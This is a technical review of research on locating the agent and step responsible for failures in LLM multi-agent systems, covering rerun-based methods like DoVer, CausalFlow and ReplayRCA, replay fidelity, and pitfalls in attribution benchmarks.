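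The researchers judged the diagnosis from both traces better in 12 pairs, about equal in 14 and worse in none. One task was to find how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. Given only the failed trace, GPT-4o blamed the agent that writes the final answer for not providing a valid one. Given both traces, it found that the coding agent had rounded the number of days incorrectly.

This is encouraging for a method that needs only one success, and the successful trace can also reveal a message that the failed team never sent. But the researchers compared the explanations by inspection, without labels for the correct agent and step, and several pairs come from the same task. The successful and failed runs also used different models, so some differences between the traces will reflect how each model usually works. A developer could mistake one of these for the cause of the failure.

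### Finer units, varied runs and shortlists

Finer units can make spectrum methods more useful when nearly all the agents take part in every run. Nguyen tried counting only messages in the last part of each trace, assuming that errors tend to occur near the end. With the last 10%, the top-ranked role matched the label on at most two of five tasks, compared with three when counting messages that resembled the final code. Agent-action-state triples are finer still, but they depend on the model that extracts them.

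More varied runs help when a fault is always present. Passos and colleagues recommend changing the test cases as well as repeating each one, since repetition varies only the agents' choices. For the birthplaces team, a developer could add questions whose lists are short enough for the web surfer to get right every time. If the original team never succeeds, changing the model can also produce a success, but it brings back the problem with AgentFixer's pairs.

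The least demanding use of a ranking is as a shortlist. Ge and colleagues count only the top-ranked triple, so their results don't show how often the correct triple is among the top three or five. Nguyen reports a top-three score, and even the best unit scored zero on all five tasks. However, that test required the three highest-ranked roles to be exactly the three that the judge model blamed most often, which is much stricter than a developer needs.

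A shortlist still shows only that the suspects are associated with failure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, says that such associations "indicate plausibility", while a controlled rerun tests the effect of changing the suspect. The developer can start with the highest-ranked suspect that suggests a specific correction, such as the vague search, and leave routine actions like planning until later.

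## Testing a suspicion by changing a message and running again

FAMAS might rank a vague web search first because it appears in every failed run, but the search could be harmless. The orchestrator may have misread the question in those runs, causing both the vague search and the wrong answer. A judge model that reads the trace can only predict whether a better search would have helped. A developer can test this by replacing the search with a precise one, keeping every earlier step the same, and letting the team continue. If the team then succeeds much more often than when it resumes with the original search, the search was a cause of the failure.

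### Keeping the earlier steps fixed

Rerunning the task from the start with a correction doesn't isolate the correction's effect, because the agents' earlier messages will change too. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) avoids this by freezing the part of the run before the targeted step. The team continues from that step in three versions: with its procedure intact, with one part broken, and with that part restored. A developer could do the same with a successful run of the birthplaces team by deleting Honolulu from the web surfer's list and then putting it back.

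A team can return to the targeted step by loading a checkpoint, as in AGDebugger, or by replaying its own record. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that replays the record. SymTrace restarts the team and intercepts every request to the language model and the tools. If a request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded answer. Otherwise, the replay stops. At the targeted step, SymTrace applies the correction and reconnects the agents to the real model and tools.

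Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs from Magentic-One and from teams built with two agent frameworks, AG2 and CrewAI. Complete reruns repeated the original failure only 68% of the time, even with the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, set to zero. The three methods that start the task over each repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, even with up to three attempts. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired about 20%.

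### How DoVer tests a suspect in each attempt

DoVer (short for "do-then-verify") automates this kind of test for agent teams. Ma and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It handles a failed run in four stages:

1. **Split the run into attempts.** A language model reads the log and finds each step where the team made or revised its plan. An attempt runs from one plan to the next.
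2. **Propose a suspect in each attempt.** The model names a step and an agent, with a reason. The suspect doesn't have to be right, because the next stages test it.
3. **Write a correction.** The model rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent. If the web surfer is the suspect, the correction still goes into the orchestrator's instruction.
4. **Resume the team.** DoVer restores the team to the suspected step, inserts the correction and lets the run continue. It does this three times for each correction.

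Splitting the run makes it possible to test several suspects separately. Ma and colleagues chose this design after reviewing the Who&When labels and finding that many runs had more than one defensible culprit.

After the reruns, GPT-5 checks whether the agents carried out the correction and how far they got. On GAIA tasks it measures progress against up to five milestones, which it takes from a human solution. With $K$ milestones, of which the original run reached $A_{\text{old}}$ and the new run $A_{\text{new}}$, progress is

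$$\text{Progress}=\frac{A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}}}{K}$$

so one extra milestone out of five counts as 20%. DoVer then puts the suspicion into one of four classes:

| Class | What happened in the three reruns |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeeded |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeeded, but in at least two the agents carried out the correction and got about one milestone further |
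| Refuted | Fewer than two succeeded, and in at least two the agents carried out the correction without getting that much further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, most often because the agents didn't carry out the correction |

Two of these names are stronger than the rules justify. A suspicion counts as validated whenever two reruns succeed, even if the agents ignored the correction and succeeded some other way. A refuted test rules out only one particular correction. The suspected step may still have caused the failure if the model wrote a poor replacement for it.

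### DoVer's results

The published Who&When logs contain only messages, which aren't enough to resume a team's run. Ma and colleagues therefore ran the Magentic-One tasks again and debugged the new failures, so their results don't test the original labels. They added easier GAIA questions (Level 1 of three) and a team called MathChat, which worked on school mathematics problems from GSMPlus. Both the teams and the debugging used GPT-4o.

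| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The mathematics figure leaves out many failures. The team failed 214 problems, but the model wrote corrections for only 141 of them, because it wrongly classified some failed runs as having no agent mistakes.

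Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that give feedback at the end of a run instead of at the suspected step. Neither succeeded on any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. This supports correcting a run where it went wrong, but the comparison is uneven because DoVer had about 12 reruns per task, spread over four attempts, while each of the other methods apparently had one try.

The debugging model doesn't have to be large. On the same GAIA tasks, 16.9% of reruns succeeded when Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote the corrections, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, 11.3% of reruns succeeded, or 14.3% when its prompt included three examples of good corrections.

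The model that writes the correction sees the correct answer to the task and is told not to reveal it, but the correction could still contain a hint. The results also apply only when somebody already knows the right answer, as with benchmark questions, which rules out most complaints from users.

### Corrections that fail and corrections that agents can't carry out

One GAIA question asks when the Tri-Rail train that carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 was due in Pompano Beach. The debugging model suspected that the web surfer had been unable to find a data file, and told it to open the file. The web surfer had already opened it. It followed the instruction, but the reruns still failed, and DoVer classed the suspicion as refuted. A developer who had trusted the diagnosis might have spent hours improving how the web surfer finds files.

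Another question asks for a NASA award number in a paper linked at the bottom of a *Universe Today* article. The orchestrator had got stuck in planning and never called the web surfer. DoVer's correction told the web surfer to jump to the end of the article and look for links to research papers. The web surfer had no action for jumping to the end, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the links. This made the test inconclusive, although the strategy was sound.

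DoVer can't repair this kind of fault because it edits only the orchestrator's messages. Ma and colleagues read the inconclusive cases by hand and found two recurring problems with the web surfer, which couldn't scroll to the bottom of a page and handled PDFs badly. After they fixed both, DoVer's corrections could solve three of the previously inconclusive tasks. When several inconclusive tests all involve the same agent, a developer has good reason to check what that agent can do.

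Partly successful tests can also show which faults remain. For a question about Apple's share price, a correction sent the team to a suitable source of historical data, but script errors and trouble with an access key stopped it from getting the answer. The new plan was right, and the remaining fault was in how the team connected to the source.

### How often an unchanged run succeeds anyway

A correction, like a manual edit, should be compared with unchanged reruns from the same point, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often those reruns succeed.

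In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) measured this for seven combinations of team and benchmark. They looked for "implicit failures", local mistakes that don't decide the outcome by themselves. For each mistake, they resumed the run twice from the same point, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two columns of figures below are their averages over 50 failed runs per row. The last two follow from the success rate with the step unchanged, assuming this rate is the same for every run in the row.

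| Team and benchmark | Success, unchanged | Success, corrected | Chance that a useless correction succeeds at least once in three | At least twice in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 8% | 0.2% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | 22% | 2% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | 26% | 3% |
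| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 63% | 19% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 81% | 38% |

On GSMPlus, a correction that did nothing would still succeed at least once in three tries about 81% of the time. DoVer's stricter rule, which requires two successes in three tries, would wrongly validate it 38% of the time. On GAIA, the same rule would almost never validate it. The calculated rate is 0.2%, but the true rate is somewhat higher because some failed runs are much more likely than others to succeed by chance when rerun.

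Luck could account for most of DoVer's successes with MathChat on GSMPlus. DoVer's success rate there was 49.0%, its highest, but Huang and colleagues got 42.1% with no correction. The two studies used different failed runs and probably different models, so the difference between these rates isn't a reliable measure of how much DoVer's corrections helped. Its 17.6% on the harder GAIA tasks is better evidence that they help, since unchanged Magentic-One runs rarely recovered.

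A run that succeeded can also fail by chance when resumed. When Huang and colleagues resumed Magentic-One runs that had originally succeeded, again without changing anything, only 36.7% succeeded a second time. A developer who makes an edit and sees a working run fail could easily blame the edit.

Small improvements take many runs to confirm. A developer would need roughly 700 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish a success rate of 49.4% from one of 42.1%, but only about 60 of each to distinguish 17.6% from 2.7%.

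Comparing with an unchanged run removes the effect of luck, but not of outside help. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been able to answer many of MMLU's multiple-choice questions that the teams could not. If its replacement for a faulty step also contained the reasoning needed to answer the question, the run would succeed whether or not the original step had caused the failure. This may partly explain the large gains on MMLU. Researchers can check this by offering similar help at a step that nobody suspects. If that rescues the run just as often, the success is only weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure.

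### Resampling each step with Causal Agent Replay

Rerunning the team without changing any messages can also help locate a failure. If the team sometimes recovers when it resumes from just before a step, but never when it resumes from just after it, the failure occurred at that step.

Suppose that in the birthplaces team the web surfer returns a complete list in 30% of fresh tries. Suppose also that the verifier notices an incomplete list 20% of the time, after which the team always gets the right answer. The chance of success from the start is then $0.3+0.7\times 0.2=0.44$. In the failed run with five steps, it changes like this:

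| Step | Chance of success if the team resumes just before it | Just after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator plans, with a harmless wrong guess | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| 2. Web surfer returns an incomplete list | 44% | 20% | 24 points |
| 3. Verifier approves the list | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 4. Coder calculates from the list | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5. Orchestrator reports the result | 0% | 0% | 0 |

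*Causal Agent Replay* resamples one step at a time and measures how much the outcomes change. It estimates the figures in the first column and gives a confidence interval for each.

You can't identify the cause from the size of the shift. In the example, resampling the orchestrator's plan rescues 44% of runs even though the guess in it was harmless, because the web surfer also gets another try. The method uses a "point of commitment" rule, which selects the latest step where resampling still has a clear effect. Here it selects step 3, the verifier's step. With few reruns, a small effect at a late step may not be distinguishable from chance, and the rule would then select an earlier step.

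When two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, measuring one step at a time counts some of the blame twice. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with Shapley values. Its test case is an artificial run with three steps that fails only if both of the first two go wrong. The published total implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The chance of failure is then:

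- 1 if both original mistakes stay in place
- 0.3 if one stays and the method resamples the other
- $0.3\times 0.3=0.09$ if the method resamples both

Keeping the first mistake raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3 if the method resamples the second step, and from 0.3 to 1 if the second mistake stays in place. The first step's Shapley value is the average of these two increases:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\bigr]=0.455$$

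The second step has the same value by symmetry, and the third has zero. The three values add up to 0.91, the difference between keeping both mistakes and resampling both. The method's estimates from simulated runs were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the exact values.

These tests show that the arithmetic works. They all use small artificial models with planted causes, and the demonstrations with agents use imitation tools, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate the method is on real failures of agent teams.

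### Prefix values and the point of no return

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this kind of decline in real failed runs. Their agents work alone and repair faults in software, so the results may not carry over to teams. The *prefix value* is the chance that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with its remaining budget of steps. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, the prefix value and the loss at that step are

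$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ \text{remaining budget}),\qquad \Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

In the birthplaces example, $V$ is the "just after" column and $\Delta_t$ is the drop. The drops in a failed run add up to the chance of success at the start, so we can assign each step a share. The web surfer would get $24/44$, or 55%, and the verifier 45%. The largest drop is at the web surfer's list, while the point-of-commitment rule selects the verifier's approval. The same reruns therefore support two different answers, much like the two ways of labelling this run by hand.

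The *point of no return* is the earliest step after which the agent has almost no chance of recovering without help. Shen and colleagues require 95% confidence that the chance is at most 15%, both at that step and at every later one they measured. A step meets this standard if 24 continuations from it all fail. A developer may still be able to rescue the run after this point by supplying a missing fact.

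To find these points, the researchers continue the agent eight times from every fifth or tenth step, look for large drops, and then run more continuations around them. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, so the method is suited to research, and a developer would not use it for every failure.

In one of 47 failed runs examined with this method, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B was fixing a spacing fault in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6, having decided to look in the wrong part of the code, it ran a harmless search for a file. It succeeded in none of the 32 continuations from the end of that step. Three judge models placed the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and a fourth placed it at step 49.

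The judges often disagreed. Shen and colleagues gave them the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 and o3 chose the same step, or both found no mistake, in only 21 of the 57 runs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed in 52, but both reported mistakes in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

For 66% of the judges' answers that named a step, the measured chance of success didn't fall at that step. This figure is approximate because most measurements used 16 continuations on each side. If a mistake lowered the chance of success from 30% to 20%, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. Still, only 7 of the 162 answers named the step with the largest drop, and sampling error is unlikely to explain so few matches.

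This is partly because many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Even the full procedure often can't identify the largest drop in such a run. In simulations based on the measured runs, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The point of no return is easier to establish because it depends on a series of failures, not on comparing drops of similar size.

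The measurements are more useful for deciding when to start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that the success rate on the affected tasks would rise from 44% to 57% if runs were restarted once a fresh start became clearly better than continuing. Restarting wherever a judge reported a mistake would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this would interrupt runs that were about to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with the predicted 45% and the 26% expected from continuing.

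### CausalFlow: trying a correction at every step

DoVer proposes one suspect per attempt, so it never tests a faulty step that the debugging model overlooks. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by trying corrections at every step except the last. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow then keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

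The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, all of them from single agents. The table compares it with two methods in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again:

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard, web research | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
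| MedBrowseComp, medical research | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

CausalFlow did much worse than Self-Refine on Python programs, where a model can rewrite the whole program, though CausalFlow's corrections were smaller. On GSM8K, it had more easy failures to repair because its agent has to record its work in a structured format. This lowered its initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for a model that answered freely. The repairs brought its accuracy back to 88.1%.

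The 42.7% is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because for most of the benchmarks nobody ran the agent again after the correction. Instead, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of these predictions by hand and lowered the repair rate to 19.9% on SealQA Hard and 38.4% on MedBrowseComp.

The model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer, as in DoVer. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 6 percentage points on MedBrowseComp and by 21 on SealQA Hard. With the answer, the rate on SealQA Hard was 21.9%, so if both figures come from comparable runs, almost none of the repairs there worked without it.

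Accepting the first success also makes false alarms more likely. A run with six steps gets up to 15 corrections. If a useless correction has a 10% chance of appearing to work, at least one of 15 useless corrections will appear to work 79% of the time. CausalFlow is therefore better for generating possible repairs than for proving which step caused the failure.

### Checking that the restored run matches the original

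These methods all assume that a resumed run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using saved states from a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

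In one test, researchers restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position of the random-number generator, so a tool that failed in the original run might work in all five copies. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. A developer who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test because the program retried failed tools. An agent, however, might react to a failed tool by changing its plan.

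Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something earlier in the run. Researchers should:

- continue the agent from a saved state with only the suspected part of its history changed, instead of inferring the result from the trace
- restore the same state without the change and compare it with the original run
- report how often the two matched, using a measure that suits the claim

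How closely a restored run must match the original depends on what the researchers want to show. They need an exact match to claim what would have happened in one particular run, but a claim about success rates needs only similar rates over many runs. The looser standard is often the only practical option when a company hosts the model and its answers vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow all intervene in some way, but that none reports how faithfully it restores a run.

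The match rate also depends on what researchers compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every action raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 matched with the resets.

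Even with a perfectly restored state, a test can be misleading if the edit corrects only part of the mistake. Suppose the web surfer sends its incomplete list to the coder and also saves it to a shared file. If the developer corrects only the message, the coder may still read the incomplete list from the file. The run would then fail again, and the list would seem not to be the cause even though it was. To test the whole mistake, the developer has to resume from before the web surfer saved the file, or correct both the file and the message.

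## Checking whether an attribution method can be trusted

Papers on failure attribution usually lead with one accuracy figure, but similar figures can come from very different tests. To compare them, a reader needs to know what the method had to predict, whether it was given the task's correct answer and the agents' inputs, how many extra runs it used, how long the traces were, and how well a trivial guess would have done.

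### What the method had to predict

Agent-level accuracy is usually much higher than step-level accuracy, so one is a poor guide to the other. Some methods don't name an agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* scores two of these by treating the agent that took the step they picked as their answer. A method can then pick the wrong step and still get the agent right, especially if that agent takes many steps, as an orchestrator does.

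The scoring rule also affects how good a method looks. In Aegis, a benchmark of conversations between agents, a judge has to name every faulty agent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a baseline that blames every agent. Under micro-F1, which gives partial credit for naming some of the faulty agents, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the baseline 49.2%. When an answer counted only if it named the exact set of faulty agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the baseline 1.5%.

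A judge can also score lower because it defines the failure step differently from the annotators. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif use runs from τ-bench, in which a single agent serves airline or retail customers. If the agent gives up without doing harm, the label marks the step where it gave up. On one set of airline runs, Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels, and it matched 85% once the prompt explained this convention.

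### What the method had to work with

Developers investigating a user's complaint rarely have the correct answer, so the score a method gets without it is more relevant to them. On Who&When's CaptainAgent runs, AgenTracer-8B found the step that caused the failure 42.9% of the time with the answer and 37.3% without it. It isn't always obvious whether a score was obtained with the answer. Naagarajan and Streif ran the code released with Who&When and found that it always supplies the answer, so a score from the unmodified code is for the easier setting.

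The agents' inputs can matter more. On TraceElephant, removing them lowered one judge's step-level accuracy from 30% to 19%. A developer whose logs contain only outputs should expect accuracy closer to 19%.

Rerunning the team provides evidence that a judge reading one trace doesn't have. FAMAS uses 20 reruns per failure, and DoVer uses three per correction. The comparison would be fairer if the judge could use a similar amount of compute, for example by reading the trace several times and taking its most common answer. This could help because a judge's answer can change between readings. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of them.

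### How long the traces were

A random guess is more likely to be right on a short trace. Who&When's Magentic-One runs average 51.6 steps and its CaptainAgent runs average 8.7, so a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset combines runs of very different difficulty. In one set of τ-bench airline runs, 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one step, so any method that names a step will get them right.

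The published figure for chance may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, put random guessing at 19.1% on the CaptainAgent runs. Naagarajan and Streif calculate 12.0% from the run lengths, which fits the average of 8.7 steps much better. If 12.0% is right, GPT-4o's original scores of 13.5% to 16.6% were slightly above chance rather than below it, and FAMAS's 23.8% was clearly above it.

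### Always naming the last step

Beating chance is not enough to show that an attribution method can be trusted, because labels tend to cluster at certain positions. Always naming the second step, without reading the log, is right 26.0% of the time on the CaptainAgent runs. That is slightly better than FAMAS and about equal to the best result in the original Who&When paper.

The effect is much stronger in the τ-bench runs. Always naming the last step is right 96% of the time on one set of retail runs, and 88% and 67% on two sets of airline runs. GPT-4o did worse than this rule on all three sets.

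The rule succeeds because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. They replayed each run against the simulated company's database and looked for the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most failures contain no such action, because the agent stopped too soon. In those cases, they labelled the step where it gave up, which is usually the last. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%).

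On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Both figures are high because the runs are short.

Canale and Soulis cite the 67% to 96% range as a finding about existing benchmarks, but it applies only to these three sets, which Naagarajan and Streif built themselves. On Who&When, always naming the last step is correct in 12% of Magentic-One runs, and always naming the first step is correct in 16% of CaptainAgent runs.

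The remedy is to subtract the score of the best trivial rule:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy of the method}-\text{accuracy of the best trivial rule}$$

Naagarajan and Streif compared published results on Who&When with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. The table includes RAFFLES, another method that uses language models to find the faulty step.

| Method | Runs | Step-level accuracy | Gain over the best trivial rule | 95% interval for the gain |
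|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | CaptainAgent | 51.6% | 35.7 points | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer-8B, with the answer | CaptainAgent | 42.9% | 27.0 points | 16 to 37 |
| Best in the original paper | CaptainAgent | 25.4% | 9.5 points | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | 17.2 points | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | 15.5 points | 2 to 29 |
| Best in the original paper | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 points | −14 to 7 |

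Several methods therefore benefit from reading the trace. By the same subtraction, FAMAS gains about 29 points on the Magentic-One runs and 8 on the CaptainAgent runs. The CaptainAgent gains would all be about 10 points smaller if measured against the rule that names the second step.

### Who&When Pro: planting the error

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid disputes over where an error occurred by planting it themselves. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inject an error there. Xu and Gao explain that the injection is an extra instruction in the agent's prompt at that step, after which the run resumes.

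The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs on tasks from 26 existing benchmarks, covering text, images and video. Each label records the agent, the step and one of 17 error types, such as a hallucination or a communication failure, according to the *whowhen pro* dataset page. The original run succeeded from the same starting point, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the planted error caused the failure, since the agents might have failed on a second try anyway.

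Xu and Gao tested models on the benchmark's 311 runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. With the benchmark's own prompt, the scores were:

| What the model had to name | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Step | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Type of error | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| All three | 25.1% | 22.8% |

The agent scores are uninformative here because ALFAgent is a single agent. With a simpler prompt, where the models had to identify only the step, GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%.

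In much of the benchmark, a step's position is a strong clue to whether it caused the failure. Xu and Gao tried a rule that picks either the last or the second-to-last step, whichever works better for each agent system. It was right on 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs and 56.0% of the Magentic-One runs, but on only two of the ALFAgent runs. On video runs, always guessing the final step scored 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

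*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 text runs from teams, excluding single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The runs from five of the systems in Xu and Gao's audit (Magentic-One, Debate, MacNet, DyLAN and MetaGPT) also total exactly 1,750. The position rule is right on 781 of these, or 45%, so a method's result on teams means little unless it is well above 45%.

The wording of a planted error can also reveal it. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step from its words alone, without using the task or the other steps. It found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents. Some planted steps begin with the words "Repetitive loop", but the classifier still found 98.4% of the ALFAgent errors after the researchers deleted such stock phrases. The classifier may be detecting traces of the injection, or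 the mistakes may be obvious from a single step, and these tests don't establish which.

In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error, which gives judges another clue to the error's location. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. So a near-perfect score from a judge trained on a benchmark's own labels is weak evidence that the judge will work on other runs.

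Attribution methods can rank differently on natural failures than on planted ones. On the 163 test failures in AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier did better on planted errors, finding 65.7% to GPT-4.1's 48.1%, but GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures, with 54.5% to the classifier's 20.0%. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures are planted. A developer needs the score on natural failures, particularly for a model like AgenTracer-8B, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained partly on planted errors.

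### Subtracting repairs that would have happened anyway

ReplayRCA compares each proposed correction with a control that repeats the agent's original action from the same point.

Suppose a judge diagnoses 10 failed runs, and the team continues five times from each correction. If 15 of the 50 continuations succeed, the repair rate is 30%. Now suppose the team resumes from the same points with its original messages, and 10 of 50 continuations succeed. The gain is

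$$\frac{15}{50}-\frac{10}{50}=30\%-20\%=10\text{ points}$$

Two-thirds of the apparent repairs would have happened without the diagnosis. The remaining 10-point gain could also be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. A developer would need nearly 300 continuations of each kind to detect a gain of this size reliably.

Canale and Soulis collected failures from a simulated online shop, where small models handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. To reduce the role of luck, they kept only failures that recurred. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and at least four of five continuations from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, with nothing changed. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps.

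Each of 13 models received the task, the list of tools and the full trace, and was told that the run had failed. The model could replace one action but could not send the agent any advice. The table shows five of the models and a baseline that repeats the agent's own action at a random step.

| Diagnosis from | Success with the correction | Success with the placebo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | 51.3 points |
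| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | 5.4% | 45.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | 42.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | 36.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | 32.3 points |
| Random step, nothing changed | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 points |

As the last row shows, without the placebo, a method that changed nothing would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The placebo also reverses the order of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, although neither order is reliable because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

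The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 47.4 points instead of 32.3, but used about 12 times as many reasoning tokens. A comparison between judges should therefore state how much computation each one used, as well as the number of reruns.

The last-step shortcut works less well under this score. When the prompt required GPT-6.1 Sol to make its correction at the final step, the model's gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. The model could still choose the action, so this was a much stronger version of the shortcut than a rule that ignores the trace.

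### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that can diagnose a finished run can intervene during one. Before each irreversible action, the model sees the run so far, and it may replace only one action in the whole run. Its prompt doesn't indicate whether the run will fail, and the test includes 25 successful runs along with the 62 failures.

Four models took both tests. These are their gains on the same 62 failing runs:

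| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Intervention during the run | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 3.2 | −8 to 14 |

A model that can explain a failure can often prevent it too. Only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse at preventing failures during the run than at explaining them. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

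False alarms were uncommon for most models. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of the 62 failing runs and 2 of the 25 successful ones, while GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 successful runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model tested only in this role, did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer choosing a model to supervise live runs should test it in that role rather than rely on its score for diagnosing finished runs. Both tests use single agents, so neither measures whether a model can catch a misunderstanding between agents.

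### Whether a correct attribution leads to a better system

Some evidence suggests that finding the right step helps. In ReplayRCA, the gain from a diagnosis was 48.1 points when the model chose the same step as most other models, and 30.5 points when it chose a different one. This comparison is only suggestive, because models may agree most on failures that are easy to repair. Feedback from AgenTracer-8B also improved the three agent systems that received it.

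Other results suggest that more accurate attribution helps agents little more than a simple diagnosis does. TRAJDEBUG finds the labelled step more often than a single request to the same model does, but agents retrying failed tasks benefited only slightly more from its diagnoses.

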